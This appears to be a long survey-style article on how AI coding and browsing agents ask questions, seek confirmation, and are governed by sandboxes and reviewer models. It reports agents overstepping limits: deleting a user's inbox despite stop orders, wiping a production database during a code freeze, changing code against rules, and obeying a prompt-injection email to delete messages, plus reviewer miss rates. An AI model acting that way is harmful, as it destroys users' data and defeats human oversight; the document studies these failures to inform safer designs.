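The weakest of the nine models passed 39% of the tasks. Even GPT-6 Astra, which could ask unlimited questions and received checked answers, misunderstood or missed some requirements and failed a third of the tasks. With only 100 tasks, the differences among the top three models could be due to chance.

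Models that understood the requirements better also built more working programs, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. A more capable model is likely to be better at both, so this doesn't show that better questions caused the success. The instructions also told every agent to clarify important details, so the scores reflect how well the agents asked, not whether they would have recognised the need to ask on their own.

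The records of the original jobs support asking early. In conversations where clients disclosed further requirements after the first request, an average of 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks thorough questions at the start could probably get most of what it needs while the client is still paying attention. The other 31% came out later, and clients may not know some of their requirements until they have seen part of the work, so it also helps to make later changes easy. Li and colleagues caution that the timestamps don't show when programming began or whether clients remained available.

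### Counting the questions that were not needed

A benchmark that scores only finished work rewards an agent for asking about everything, because it has no penalty for taking up a simulated user's time. Several studies from 2026 try to correct this. *CONTRA* (2026) evaluates agents on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 fully specified ones, and allows at most five questions per task. It records the share of questions that match something the agent needed to know and hadn't already asked about. For complete coding products, it also counts how many of the 80 fully specified tasks prompt a question. *ClarEval* (2026) favours agents that clear up a request with as little interaction as possible, on the grounds that excessive or fragmented questions tire the user.

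*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates the benefit of clarifying questions without simulating the answers. When an agent asks for clarification, the benchmark replaces that run's result with the average from three runs in which the same agent had full instructions. This method is simple, but it assumes that one question would elicit all the missing information. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' experiment, models succeeded much less often after asking several questions than they did with full reports, so the estimate probably overstates the benefit of asking. *AM-Bench* also counts requests for approval and permission as clarification, so it doesn't separate misunderstood goals from uncertainty about what the agent is allowed to do.

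Training can also improve the questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect an agent's success and uses the results to decide which questions to reward in training. This is closer to the value calculation than rewarding questions that merely sound relevant. The reward could also subtract a penalty for each question, which would have to vary with how busy the user is.

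### Hedwig and learning from earlier answers

An agent that remembers earlier answers doesn't need to ask the same question again. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's decisions. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

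Hedwig stores the developer's corrections and design decisions as short notes, and the harness adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Separately, a statistical model scores each proposed action from 13 features, including the size of the change, how security-sensitive it is, and how often the developer approved or refused similar actions. In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 run silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 run but appear in a summary, and those below 0.20 require approval. The scoring changes after every decision. The developer can also set fixed rules, such as a ban on editing certain files, which the harness enforces regardless of the score.

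In the demonstration, the agent had to add a summary feature to a small program and found two reasonable designs, one consistent with the existing code and one simpler. It asked the developer which to use, and the developer chose the consistent design and explained why. In the next session, the agent used the stored explanation to extend the feature without asking again. If a stored answer prevents five later questions of three minutes each, it saves 15 minutes in addition to any rework it avoids, provided the answer still applies.

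Shukla and colleagues evaluated approval requests, not questions about intent. They compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks involving 11 file changes. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Claude Code written rules describing the same preferences. Another language model judged which changes each developer would have wanted to review.

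| Agent and developer | Check-ins | Wanted by the developer | Wanted but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code with rules, cautious | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Code without rules, cautious | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code with rules, permissive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig made four more check-ins than Claude Code with rules and caught two more changes. That is worthwhile if missing a change is more than twice as bad as making an extra check-in. Shukla and colleagues put an extra check-in at two seconds of the developer's time, which would make the check-ins easy to justify, but each could take several minutes from someone who is busy with other work. The permissive developer gained nothing from Hedwig's four check-ins.

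The evaluation was a single run with no real users, and Hedwig had a history of decisions to learn from while Claude Code had only the rules. Shukla and colleagues describe it as illustrative. It does show that written instructions to ask are unreliable, since Claude Code changed two function signatures (the inputs a function accepts) even though its rules told it to ask first.

Hedwig may also wrongly infer from approvals that a developer prefers fewer check-ins. It makes this inference once the developer has approved at least 90% of actions. Claude Code users as a group approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so many would meet that threshold, including careful users who rarely see a bad action. Explicit corrections and answers to design questions are better evidence of what a developer wants. Hedwig does let developers withdraw trust from one area of the code without erasing everything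 else it has learned.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's study of real use suggests that Claude asks more questions when a task is harder. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic's summary of the study gives a separate finding, that on the most complex tasks Claude asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

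According to the software vendor Cosmic, on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. If the 16.4% figure is right, the first finding implies that Claude asked in less than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But a complex task also gives an agent more decisions to make in each turn, so the rate could double even if Claude were no better at recognising which decisions were doubtful. Anthropic also cautions that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as plan mode might affect the figures. According to its documentation, clarifying questions are especially common in plan mode, so the increase could be partly due to users choosing that mode for difficult work.

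Nearly half of Claude's reasons for stopping concerned what the user wanted, and the most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). The value of these stops is hard to judge because Anthropic grouped them by topic and didn't measure whether the answers changed the work. Asking is worthwhile when the approaches lead to different products or would be hard to reverse. If they differ only in how the code is organised, and the user has no opinion, the agent could choose one and mention it in its closing message.

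Interruptions are indirect evidence that an agent didn't ask a question it should have. People most often interrupt Claude Code to supply technical context or a correction. A question at the start would have made some of these interruptions unnecessary, but others probably corrected errors that no question would have revealed.

### What models are told, and what users complain about

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it encourages other developers to do the same. In programs built on Claude Code's software, Claude asks multiple-choice questions when it needs direction on a task with several valid approaches. Users can answer these briefly, so the interruption takes less time. The format also limits users to the interpretations Claude offers, unless they write their own answer.

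Other instructions discourage questions. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complained that Claude Code kept starting work he hadn't approved and making large errors by reading too much into his requests. When he investigated, the agent produced a paragraph that was supposedly part of its built-in instructions. According to the paragraph, the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer mid-task, and the agent should "proceed without asking" with reversible actions that followed from the original request. The agent was to stop only for destructive actions and real changes of scope.

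The agent supplied this text, and models can misreport their instructions, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic wrote. If the text is genuine, its reasoning is sound for an unattended session, where a question may hold up the work for hours. But Milco was present, and answering a question would have taken him little time. The reversibility test also misses much of his complaint, because an agent can completely undo an unwanted feature and still have wasted an hour of the user's time.

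Some users also complain about too many questions. AI Productivity's *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit* reports that users of Claude Opus 4.7 were annoyed when it halted midway through long coding tasks to ask whether to stop. Some of its multiple-choice questions included an option to pause and continue later. These users said the questions seemed to come at random points rather than between natural stages of the work.

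These questions fail the value test even if they take very little time to answer. A user who asks for a complete piece of work has already said they want it finished, so they almost certainly don't want to stop at a random point. In Milco's case, by contrast, there was real doubt about what he wanted. Telling a model to ask less often could stop the pointless questions but make his problem worse, and telling it to ask more often could do the reverse.

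Neither account shows how common the problem is, and people rarely write about an agent that asked a sensible question. But both complaints can be true of the same agent, which may ask too often whether to continue and too rarely what to build. A better instruction would tell the model whether the user is available, what kinds of decisions they want to make themselves, and how much work a wrong guess would waste.

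## Confirmations and handovers in browsing and everyday computer tasks

Agents that browse the web or operate a computer for everyday tasks place orders, send messages and clear out inboxes. These actions often affect other people immediately, and many are hard to undo. By contrast, developers can usually restore a file that a coding agent has damaged, because they keep a history of their code.

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was a browsing agent that looked at screenshots and used a cursor and keyboard. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model without its safeguards on 100 requests like those it expected from users. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient,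 a medication reminder with the wrong date, the wrong item in a food order, and two cases of removing labels from emails in bulk.

At that error rate, a confirmation is easy to justify. Suppose each task needs one confirmation, which takes 16 seconds and catches half of the serious errors. With five serious errors per 100 tasks, confirmations save time overall if each serious error would take up more than about 11 minutes of the user's time. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes. At one serious error in 200 tasks, the threshold rises to nearly two hours.

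Sandboxes help less with browsing than with code. Running the browser on a remote machine keeps the agent away from the files on the user's computer. But an agent can't book a flight or answer an email without access to the user's real account, and once it has signed in, the remote machine doesn't limit what it can do in that account.

The harness also has less information to work with than it does with a coding agent. It can check a coding agent's request for a delete command, but an agent that works through the screen may only request a click at a certain position. That request looks the same whether the button opens a menu or places an order. A website's address is far easier to check, and Google's design for its Chrome browser reflects this difference. 9to5Google reported that the software compares each site with a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and requires the user's confirmation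 before the agent opens a site on the list. Before making a purchase or sending a message, however, the agent "will try to pause", so whether it pauses depends on the model.

"Place order" is easier for users to understand than the shell commands developers are asked to approve, but the page may also contain a pre-ticked box that starts a subscription. Many agents also act through direct connections to email, calendars and banks, where each action has a technical name. Yan argues that people without a software background need to judge whether an action spends money, publishes or deletes something, or reads private data, and these names often don't make that clear.

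### How an agent buys a pair of shoes

OpenAI used a shoe purchase to explain its policy for Operator. After the user asks for the shoes, the agent searches for them, opens the shop's website and puts a pair in the basket without stopping. In the part of the model's instructions published in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, OpenAI told it to ask before the final step of any task with effects outside the browser, and not to ask before adding items to a cart.

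If the shop requires an account, the agent hands control to the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the user took over the browser to type passwords and payment details, and Operator neither collected nor took screenshots of what the user typed. The user then returned control to the agent.

At the checkout, the agent describes what it is about to do and asks whether to proceed. The user can look at the basket before answering. The agent clicks the final button only after the user agrees.

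On some websites, such as email services, Operator went beyond asking for confirmation and used a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, watch mode came on when the agent entered a sensitive account and stayed on for the rest of the task.

Watch mode can remove most of the benefit of delegating. If an agent needs 20 minutes to sort an inbox, the user spends 20 minutes watching it, whereas a single confirmation might take 20 seconds. A user who could sort the inbox in ten minutes would save time by doing it themselves. Watch mode also checks only that the user is present and active, not that they are following what the agent does.

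Early users noticed the delays. Futurism quoted one who called Operator "simply too slow" and complained that it failed to ask for help when it clearly needed it.

### How reliably the agent asks

OpenAI tested whether Operator asked for confirmation when its policy required it. On 607 tasks in 20 categories, it asked an average of 92% of the time. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a rate of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of limitations in the test. ChatGPT agent's rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

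An agent with a 92% confirmation rate can still miss confirmations over a long task. If it takes ten actions that need confirmation and has an independent 92% chance of asking about each, the chance that it asks about all ten is only 43%. The misses are probably not independent, since an agent that overlooks one kind of action may overlook it every time. The rate also doesn't count needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%.

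OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. If that means 90% fewer mistakes take effect, users of an agent that asks 92% of the time would have to catch 98% of the mistakes they are asked about. If they catch 60%, the share of overreach that people refused when Yan asked them about every action, the reduction is 55%. Users may spot a wrong address or date more easily than overreach, but only if the confirmation shows it.

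According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent could ask the user for feedback and, in some cases, continue if the user didn't give any. This may avoid a delay when the agent is choosing a restaurant, but it should make a payment only if the user explicitly approves.

### What the products do in 2026

OpenAI has since replaced both products. Its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser on OpenAI's computers. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, it needs the user's approval before using a website by default. Users can instead let ChatGPT approve sites after checking their relevance and risk, or always allow them, which OpenAI discourages. Consequential actions need a separate confirmation under all three settings.

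Anthropic's equivalent, Claude in Chrome, works in the user's own browser. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, by default Claude in the newer side panel reviews each action for safety, blocks anything it judges unsafe and asks the user only when needed. In Google's auto browse, the user first approves a plan. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists the later steps at which the agent should stop.

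| Step | ChatGPT Work | Claude in Chrome, default mode of the newer side panel | Chrome auto browse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a website | Asks by default | Asks for certain sites, including financial ones | Asks for sites with highly sensitive financial or health data |
| Logging in | User fills in a form | Asks before entering sensitive information | User signs in or permits the password manager to do so |
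| Sending a message | Asks, if consequential | May proceed after a safety check | Asks |
| Buying something | Asks | Not allowed | Asks, or hands over the final step |
| Deleting permanently | Asks, if consequential | Not allowed | Asks before changing the user's data |

In the pilot version, users could confirm a purchase and let Claude complete it, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic has since banned purchases, which turns a ten-second confirmation into a handover because the user has to complete the checkout. But having to press the button gives the user a reason to look at the page, and it prevents them from approving the order by reflex from a chat window.

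The vendors have also tried to make logins less disruptive. Until August 2026, ChatGPT Work's browser couldn't sign in to websites. Now the agent stops at a login page and displays a form, where the user types the password and any security code. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI says the model never sees the password. The session stays open, so later tasks may not need the same handover. Google goes further by letting its password manager sign in for the agent once the user has given permission.

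Each of these changes avoids repeated stops by giving the agent continuing access. Later confirmations then matter more, because the login no longer interrupts an agent that has misunderstood its task. When a login does require a handover, the wait can be long. Gemini Spark, Google's general assistant, can continue a task in a remote browser after the user closes their laptop, but if a website requires a login, the task waits until the user comes back.

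Google warns that Gemini may complete a purchase without permission, and that it may ask the user to take over a step it could have done itself. Google calls monitoring the most important protection, and advises particular care with important tasks and with financial, legal or medical sites. Following that advice closely would use up much of the time that auto browse saves.

### The inbox that an agent deleted

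In a case Yan recounts, a safety researcher (Meta's AI safety director, according to Fast Company) told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to.

Her instruction was only a request to the model, and nothing outside the model enforced it. If the harness had required confirmation, it would have blocked the first deletion until she answered.

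Her order to stop had the same weakness. A typed message works only if the model reads and follows it, while a stop button that ends the agent's process works regardless of what the model does. Even a working stop button wouldn't have restored the messages the agent had already deleted.

One case can't show how often this happens, and the agent was not an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google product. But eWeek reported a similar result from tests Anthropic ran before the Chrome pilot, without the safeguards in place. A fake email contained an instruction to delete all the user's messages "for security reasons", and Claude deleted them without asking.

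A user's rules are easier to enforce when the agent deletes email through a connection to the mail service instead of clicking on the screen, because the harness can detect which function the agent calls. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and such services. A language model reads the description of each function and labels its consequences, such as spending or deleting. The program then applies the user's rule for that consequence, which can be "allow", "ask" or "never".

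The labels were good, but not enough to rely on alone. On 100 functions Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main consequence 90% of the time. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one kind of action, the program failed to stop 14% of the functions it should have blocked, and blocked 4% that it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised needless stops to 7%. Yan didn't test descriptions written to mislead the model.

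### Approving each action, automated review or standing rules

In the experiment with 113 people outside the software industry, Yan compared three ways of deciding what an agent may do. One group approved or refused each of the 18 actions. For a second group, a language model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the user. The third group set four standing rules in advance. Yan fixed the model's decisions and the category of each action beforehand, so labelling mistakes couldn't affect the results.

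| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Standing rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, the share of unrequested actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower in the rule-setting group than in the group that approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through. The share was also 14.5 points lower than in the automated-review group, but this difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most actions that the tasks required went ahead under all three designs.

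The late recruits, who all joined the rule-setting group, don't explain the result. When Yan left them out, only 16 people remained in that group, and the gap between it and per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% but saved only an estimated 12.9 seconds in total, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. This is partly because setting the rules took about 31 seconds per person. Answering prompts then took about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for people who approved every action. People who kept the same rules for a second day might therefore save about 44 seconds that day, and Yan expects the savings to accumulate. People who received fewer prompts also took longer over each one, about nine seconds with rules and 12 with automated review, compared with eight for people who approved every action.

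Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never", so the rules settled few decisions. In the simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have stopped two kinds of overreach without blocking anything the tasks needed, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they couldn't have known how "never" would turn out when they set the rule.

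When prompted, people often approved actions they had earlier opposed. Before the session, Yan asked everyone about similar situations. In the rule-setting group, 56 prompts concerned overreach that the person had said the assistant should never carry out on its own, and people approved 24 of them. The experiment doesn't show why, though they may have changed their minds once they saw the details. A person who chooses "ask" as the cautious option may end up allowing more than they intended.

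Human decisions showed the same weakness when a model chose which actions needed confirmation. The model sent users all seven overreaching actions, along with three that the tasks required, and people approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking all ten actions instead of asking would have prevented the overreach, but the agent would also have failed to book the airport ride the user had requested. The model judged only 18 scripted actions, so catching all seven overreaching ones is weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere.

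Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, although the designs differed in how much overreach they allowed. A survey that measures only users' sense of control could therefore miss a large loss of protection.

Yan suggests that a system could learn narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient, and ask the user to confirm them. For reversible actions, it could show a short countdown and proceed unless the user cancels, so the user would spend no time on actions they are happy with. Because silence would count as consent, a countdown would be a poor choice for payments or for users who have left the screen.

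### Why people caught more than coding testers did

People asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment stopped about 60% of the overreach, while the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's coding study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Differences in the number of prompts explain little of this gap. Yan's participants answered fewer prompts than some of the testers, but even testers who saw the dangerous command early usually approved it.

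The share of prompts about bad actions may matter more, since seven of Yan's 18 prompts concerned overreach, while Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command. But a higher share doesn't keep improving people's decisions. With automated review, Yan's experiment had fewer prompts and seven in ten concerned overreach, but people stopped slightly less of it.

The wording probably explains part of the gap too. Anyone can compare "Read your private messages" with what they asked for, but judging a shell command takes technical knowledge. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, only the approval screen differed between groups. People approved fewer harmful requests when the screen explained more, and they scored 82% rather than 57% on questions about what they had read.

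The comparison also depends on what counts as a bad action. Most of Yan's participants saw nothing wrong with an unrequested call to the airport. Excluding that action, people who approved everything individually stopped 68% of the overreach. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much of the gap each cause explains. Because overreach would be much rarer in everyday use, the 60% rate is probably too high a forecast for real assistants.

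### What people miss while they watch

People can watch the screen and still miss what matters. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes, false urgency and hidden terms. Each person completed eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator on eight others, which kept the agent's behaviour constant. Participants could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it play, or object by skipping the task.

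| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that the site had chosen in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Misleadingly worded questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Requests for unnecessary personal information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Compulsory registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervision helped with ten of the 16 designs, made no difference with four and made things worse with two. Averaged over all 16, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The percentages for individual designs are rough because each comes from only about ten people. Some of the improvement may have come from Operator, which Tang and colleagues chose because it had resisted manipulation better than the other agents they tested.

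People often avoided a manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, but this left their work unfinished. A product team that counted only avoided harms would miss the unfinished work.

Supervisors also noticed manipulation less often, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed the others on the page. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then realised on returning to the site that they might be too small.

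The display, which put the agent's written plan beside its actions, added to the effort. Eight people described switching between the two and sometimes missing an action, and thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Interpreting the agent left them less attention for checking the website.

Explicit confirmations were better at getting people's attention. Participants almost always examined the agent's actions when it asked them to, such as before it placed an order. They were happy to let it fill in forms and search settings, but they wanted to choose the product themselves. One asked for the three best options before the agent decided. If an agent stops only at the checkout, it has already chosen the product, and a user who checks the price and address may never see the alternatives.

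## How vendors replaced user prompts, 2024 to 2026

Until late 2025, Claude Code users could either approve actions one by one or let nearly everything run. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have since turned to sandboxes and reviewer models, which leave fewer decisions to the user. By late November 2026, a reviewer model was the default in Claude Code and, for new users, in Cursor.

| When | Change |
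|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic adds a sandbox to Claude Code |
| By February 2026 | Cursor has sandboxes on macOS, Linux and Windows |
| March 2026 | Anthropic offers auto mode, which uses a reviewer model, to Team customers as a research preview |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases Auto-review, a reviewer model for Codex |
| By June 2026 | Cursor releases its own Auto-review and makes it the default for new users |
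| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October 2026 | Anthropic's planned date for making auto mode the default in most Claude apps on those plans |
| By late November 2026 | Auto mode is the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

### Approving every action or none

In October 2025, Claude Code was still read-only by default. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it asked before changing a file or running a command, except for a few harmless ones such as "echo", which prints text. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task under these rules and walk away. The main alternative was bypass mode.

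*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar choice in OpenAI's Codex before April 2026. The default mode ran local commands in a sandbox and stopped for approval whenever the agent needed to go outside it, often for an ordinary network request. Full Access mode had no sandbox boundary. Even inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had added rules that let any command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox.

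In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that the coding agent on Replit, a platform for building apps, had deleted his production database after he told it to change nothing during a code freeze. As with the safety researcher who lost her email, nothing outside the model enforced his instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases. An agent working on the development copy can then make the same mistake without destroying the real data.

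### How a sandbox removes prompts

Sandboxes apply the same idea to the user's computer. Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands change files only in the current project and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces both limits on the commands and any programs they start, including scripts like "setup.py", whose effects a prompt doesn't reveal.

Suppose an agent fixing a bug edits five files, runs the tests 20 times and downloads one package from a new website. If the harness requires approval for every action, the user answers 26 prompts. With a sandbox, the edits and tests run without prompts, and the user answers only one, for the download.

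Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two results could be consistent, because agents also stop for reasons other than permission. If permission prompts made up 48% of all stops, an 84% cut in prompts would reduce stops by 40%. Neither company describes a randomised comparison, so differences in the work may account for part of either figure.

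About a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox by February 2026. If those requests would otherwise have caused stops at the same rate as the rest, the 40% reduction in stops among sandboxed requests amounted to a reduction of about 13% across all requests on those platforms.

Sandboxes also create work. Many routine steps in building and testing software need network access or unusual privileges, so a strict sandbox can break them. Cursor's engineers found that agents often repeated a blocked command unchanged. The agents recovered much better once the error message included the limit they had hit and, in some cases, a recommendation to ask for wider access. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

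An agent can't deploy a program or send an email entirely inside a sandbox, so the approval prompts that remain concern more consequential actions, on average, than the ones the sandbox removes. Each remaining prompt is more worth answering, but a long task can still wait overnight for one approval.

Narrower technical checks can also settle some of these cases. Claude Code on the web runs each session in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers and keeps the user's real login details outside it. When the agent sends code to the team's server, a separate program checks the request, for instance confirming that it goes only to the branch set up for that session, and then supplies the login. Nobody has to approve the request, and the agent never holds a login that would give it wider access.

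### One action under a reviewer model

Reviewer models decide on the actions that neither a rule nor a sandbox can settle. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* lists the order as stored rules, then the sandbox, then the reviewer. Claude Code and Codex differ in detail but also leave the user until late in the process. The agent that was told to "clean up old branches" and tried to delete them from the team's server would go through these steps:

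1. **Allow rules.** The harness checks whether a stored rule already permits the command. Here, none does. In auto mode, Claude Code also sets aside the user's broadest rules, such as one permitting any Python program, so that the reviewer can check those commands.
2. **Sandbox.** Deleting a branch on the server requires network access, so the command can't run in a closed sandbox.
3. **Review.** The harness sends the command and the conversation to the reviewer. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. The user mentioned neither the server nor a particular branch.
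4. **Block and reason.** The command doesn't run. In Claude Code, the agent usually receives the name of the rule it broke, while the reviewer in Codex returns an explanation.
5. **Another attempt.** The agent looks for a safer way to make progress. It could delete only local branches that the team has already merged, and list the others in its closing message.
6. **The user.** If there is no safer way, the agent asks. Claude Code also returns to ordinary prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

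OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stricter limit in Codex, where the turn ends after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. After a refusal, the harness tells the agent to take a materially safer course or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by other means. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals.

When the agent does ask, "yes, go ahead" may not be enough. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user has to name the action and the specific detail that makes it dangerous, so "delete these four branches from the server" would count but repeating "clean up the branches" would not. This makes a permission prompt more like a clarifying question, because the user has to state what they want.

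Anthropic reports a case in which the process worked as intended. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next. A person watching for destructive commands might have missed the attempt because it deleted nothing.

### What the reviewer gets to see

Vendors disagree about how much information a reviewer should have.

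| Product | Information the reviewer receives | Can it look for more? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, when the harness makes its own review request | The user's messages, the project's instructions and the agent's actions, without the agent's explanations or most results | Generally not, though the harness adds some facts, such as whether a deletion would destroy unsaved work |
| Codex | A condensed transcript with the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions | Yes, but it rarely does |
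| Cursor | The proposed action in context | Yes, it can read and search project files |

Anthropic leaves the agent's explanations out of what the reviewer sees so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. It also leaves out the results of the agent's actions so that hostile instructions in a file or web page don't reach the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, adding this material also made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Without it, however, the reviewer lacks some useful facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer may not know whether the number came from a reliable list or the agent made it up.

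Cursor puts more weight on context. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, point out that nobody can judge a command to run a script without knowing what the script contains, so Cursor's reviewer can open the file. This helps with prompts that a careful human often can't assess, but it takes time and gives the reviewer more text that could mislead it.

Claude Code's reviewer works in two stages. A fast check gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If the fast check would block an action, a slower check reasons about the same information before deciding. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. Both stages together blocked 0.4%, but missed more harmful actions than the fast check alone.

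The illustration below applies those rates to 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful.

| Reviewer | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 849 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Both checks | 40 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

The second check avoids about 800 needless blocks but lets through one more harmful action. Of the remaining 48 blocks, 40 are still mistakes. A high share of mistakes is unavoidable when harmful actions are rare, which is why vendors return blocks to the agent first. If every block became a prompt, users would again mostly be approving harmless actions.

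### How often the user still has to answer

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of Auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and the agent asked the user | 3 |

In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. With Auto-review, only three did, a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues put the usual reduction at roughly 200-fold and caution that the ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes other settings that reduce stops for the company's internal users, including a list of websites that Codex can reach freely and rules that let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox.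 A company without those settings would send more actions to the reviewer.

Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode have at least one interruption. The 0.03% rate in OpenAI's snapshot is per action, so it's impossible to tell which product interrupts people more without knowing the average number of actions in a Cursor chat. If each action had that 0.03% chance of interrupting the user, a chat with 240 actions would have a 7% chance of at least one interruption. If Cursor's chats average only 20 actions, its agents interrupt users about 12 times as often per action as OpenAI's.

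Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocked, so its base differs from those of the earlier figures. The agent can often recover from a block without the user. At that rate, a session with 200 harmless actions would have a 55% chance of at least one needless block, though the user might not be interrupted. According to Anthropic, one customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one block in about 10% of its sessions after mid-May 2026. That figure includes justified blocks and doesn't measure how many blocks led to a question.

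Codex refuses about 1% of the actions it reviews and Cursor about 4%, but these shares aren't comparable either. Cursor's reviewer could be stricter, its customers could attempt riskier things, or its sandbox and rules could filter out more of the harmless actions first, leaving a larger share of doubtful ones to review.

All three vendors nonetheless report that users have far fewer decisions to make. At 20 seconds each, 720 prompts would take a user four hours, and three would take a minute. Counting the time users need to resume other work would widen the gap.

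### What reviewer models miss

Error rates for harmful actions vary with the test.

| Reviewer | Test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach by Claude | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases of overreach | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions, three categories | 0.7% |
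| Codex, April 2026 | The same kind of attack, all categories | 9.8% |

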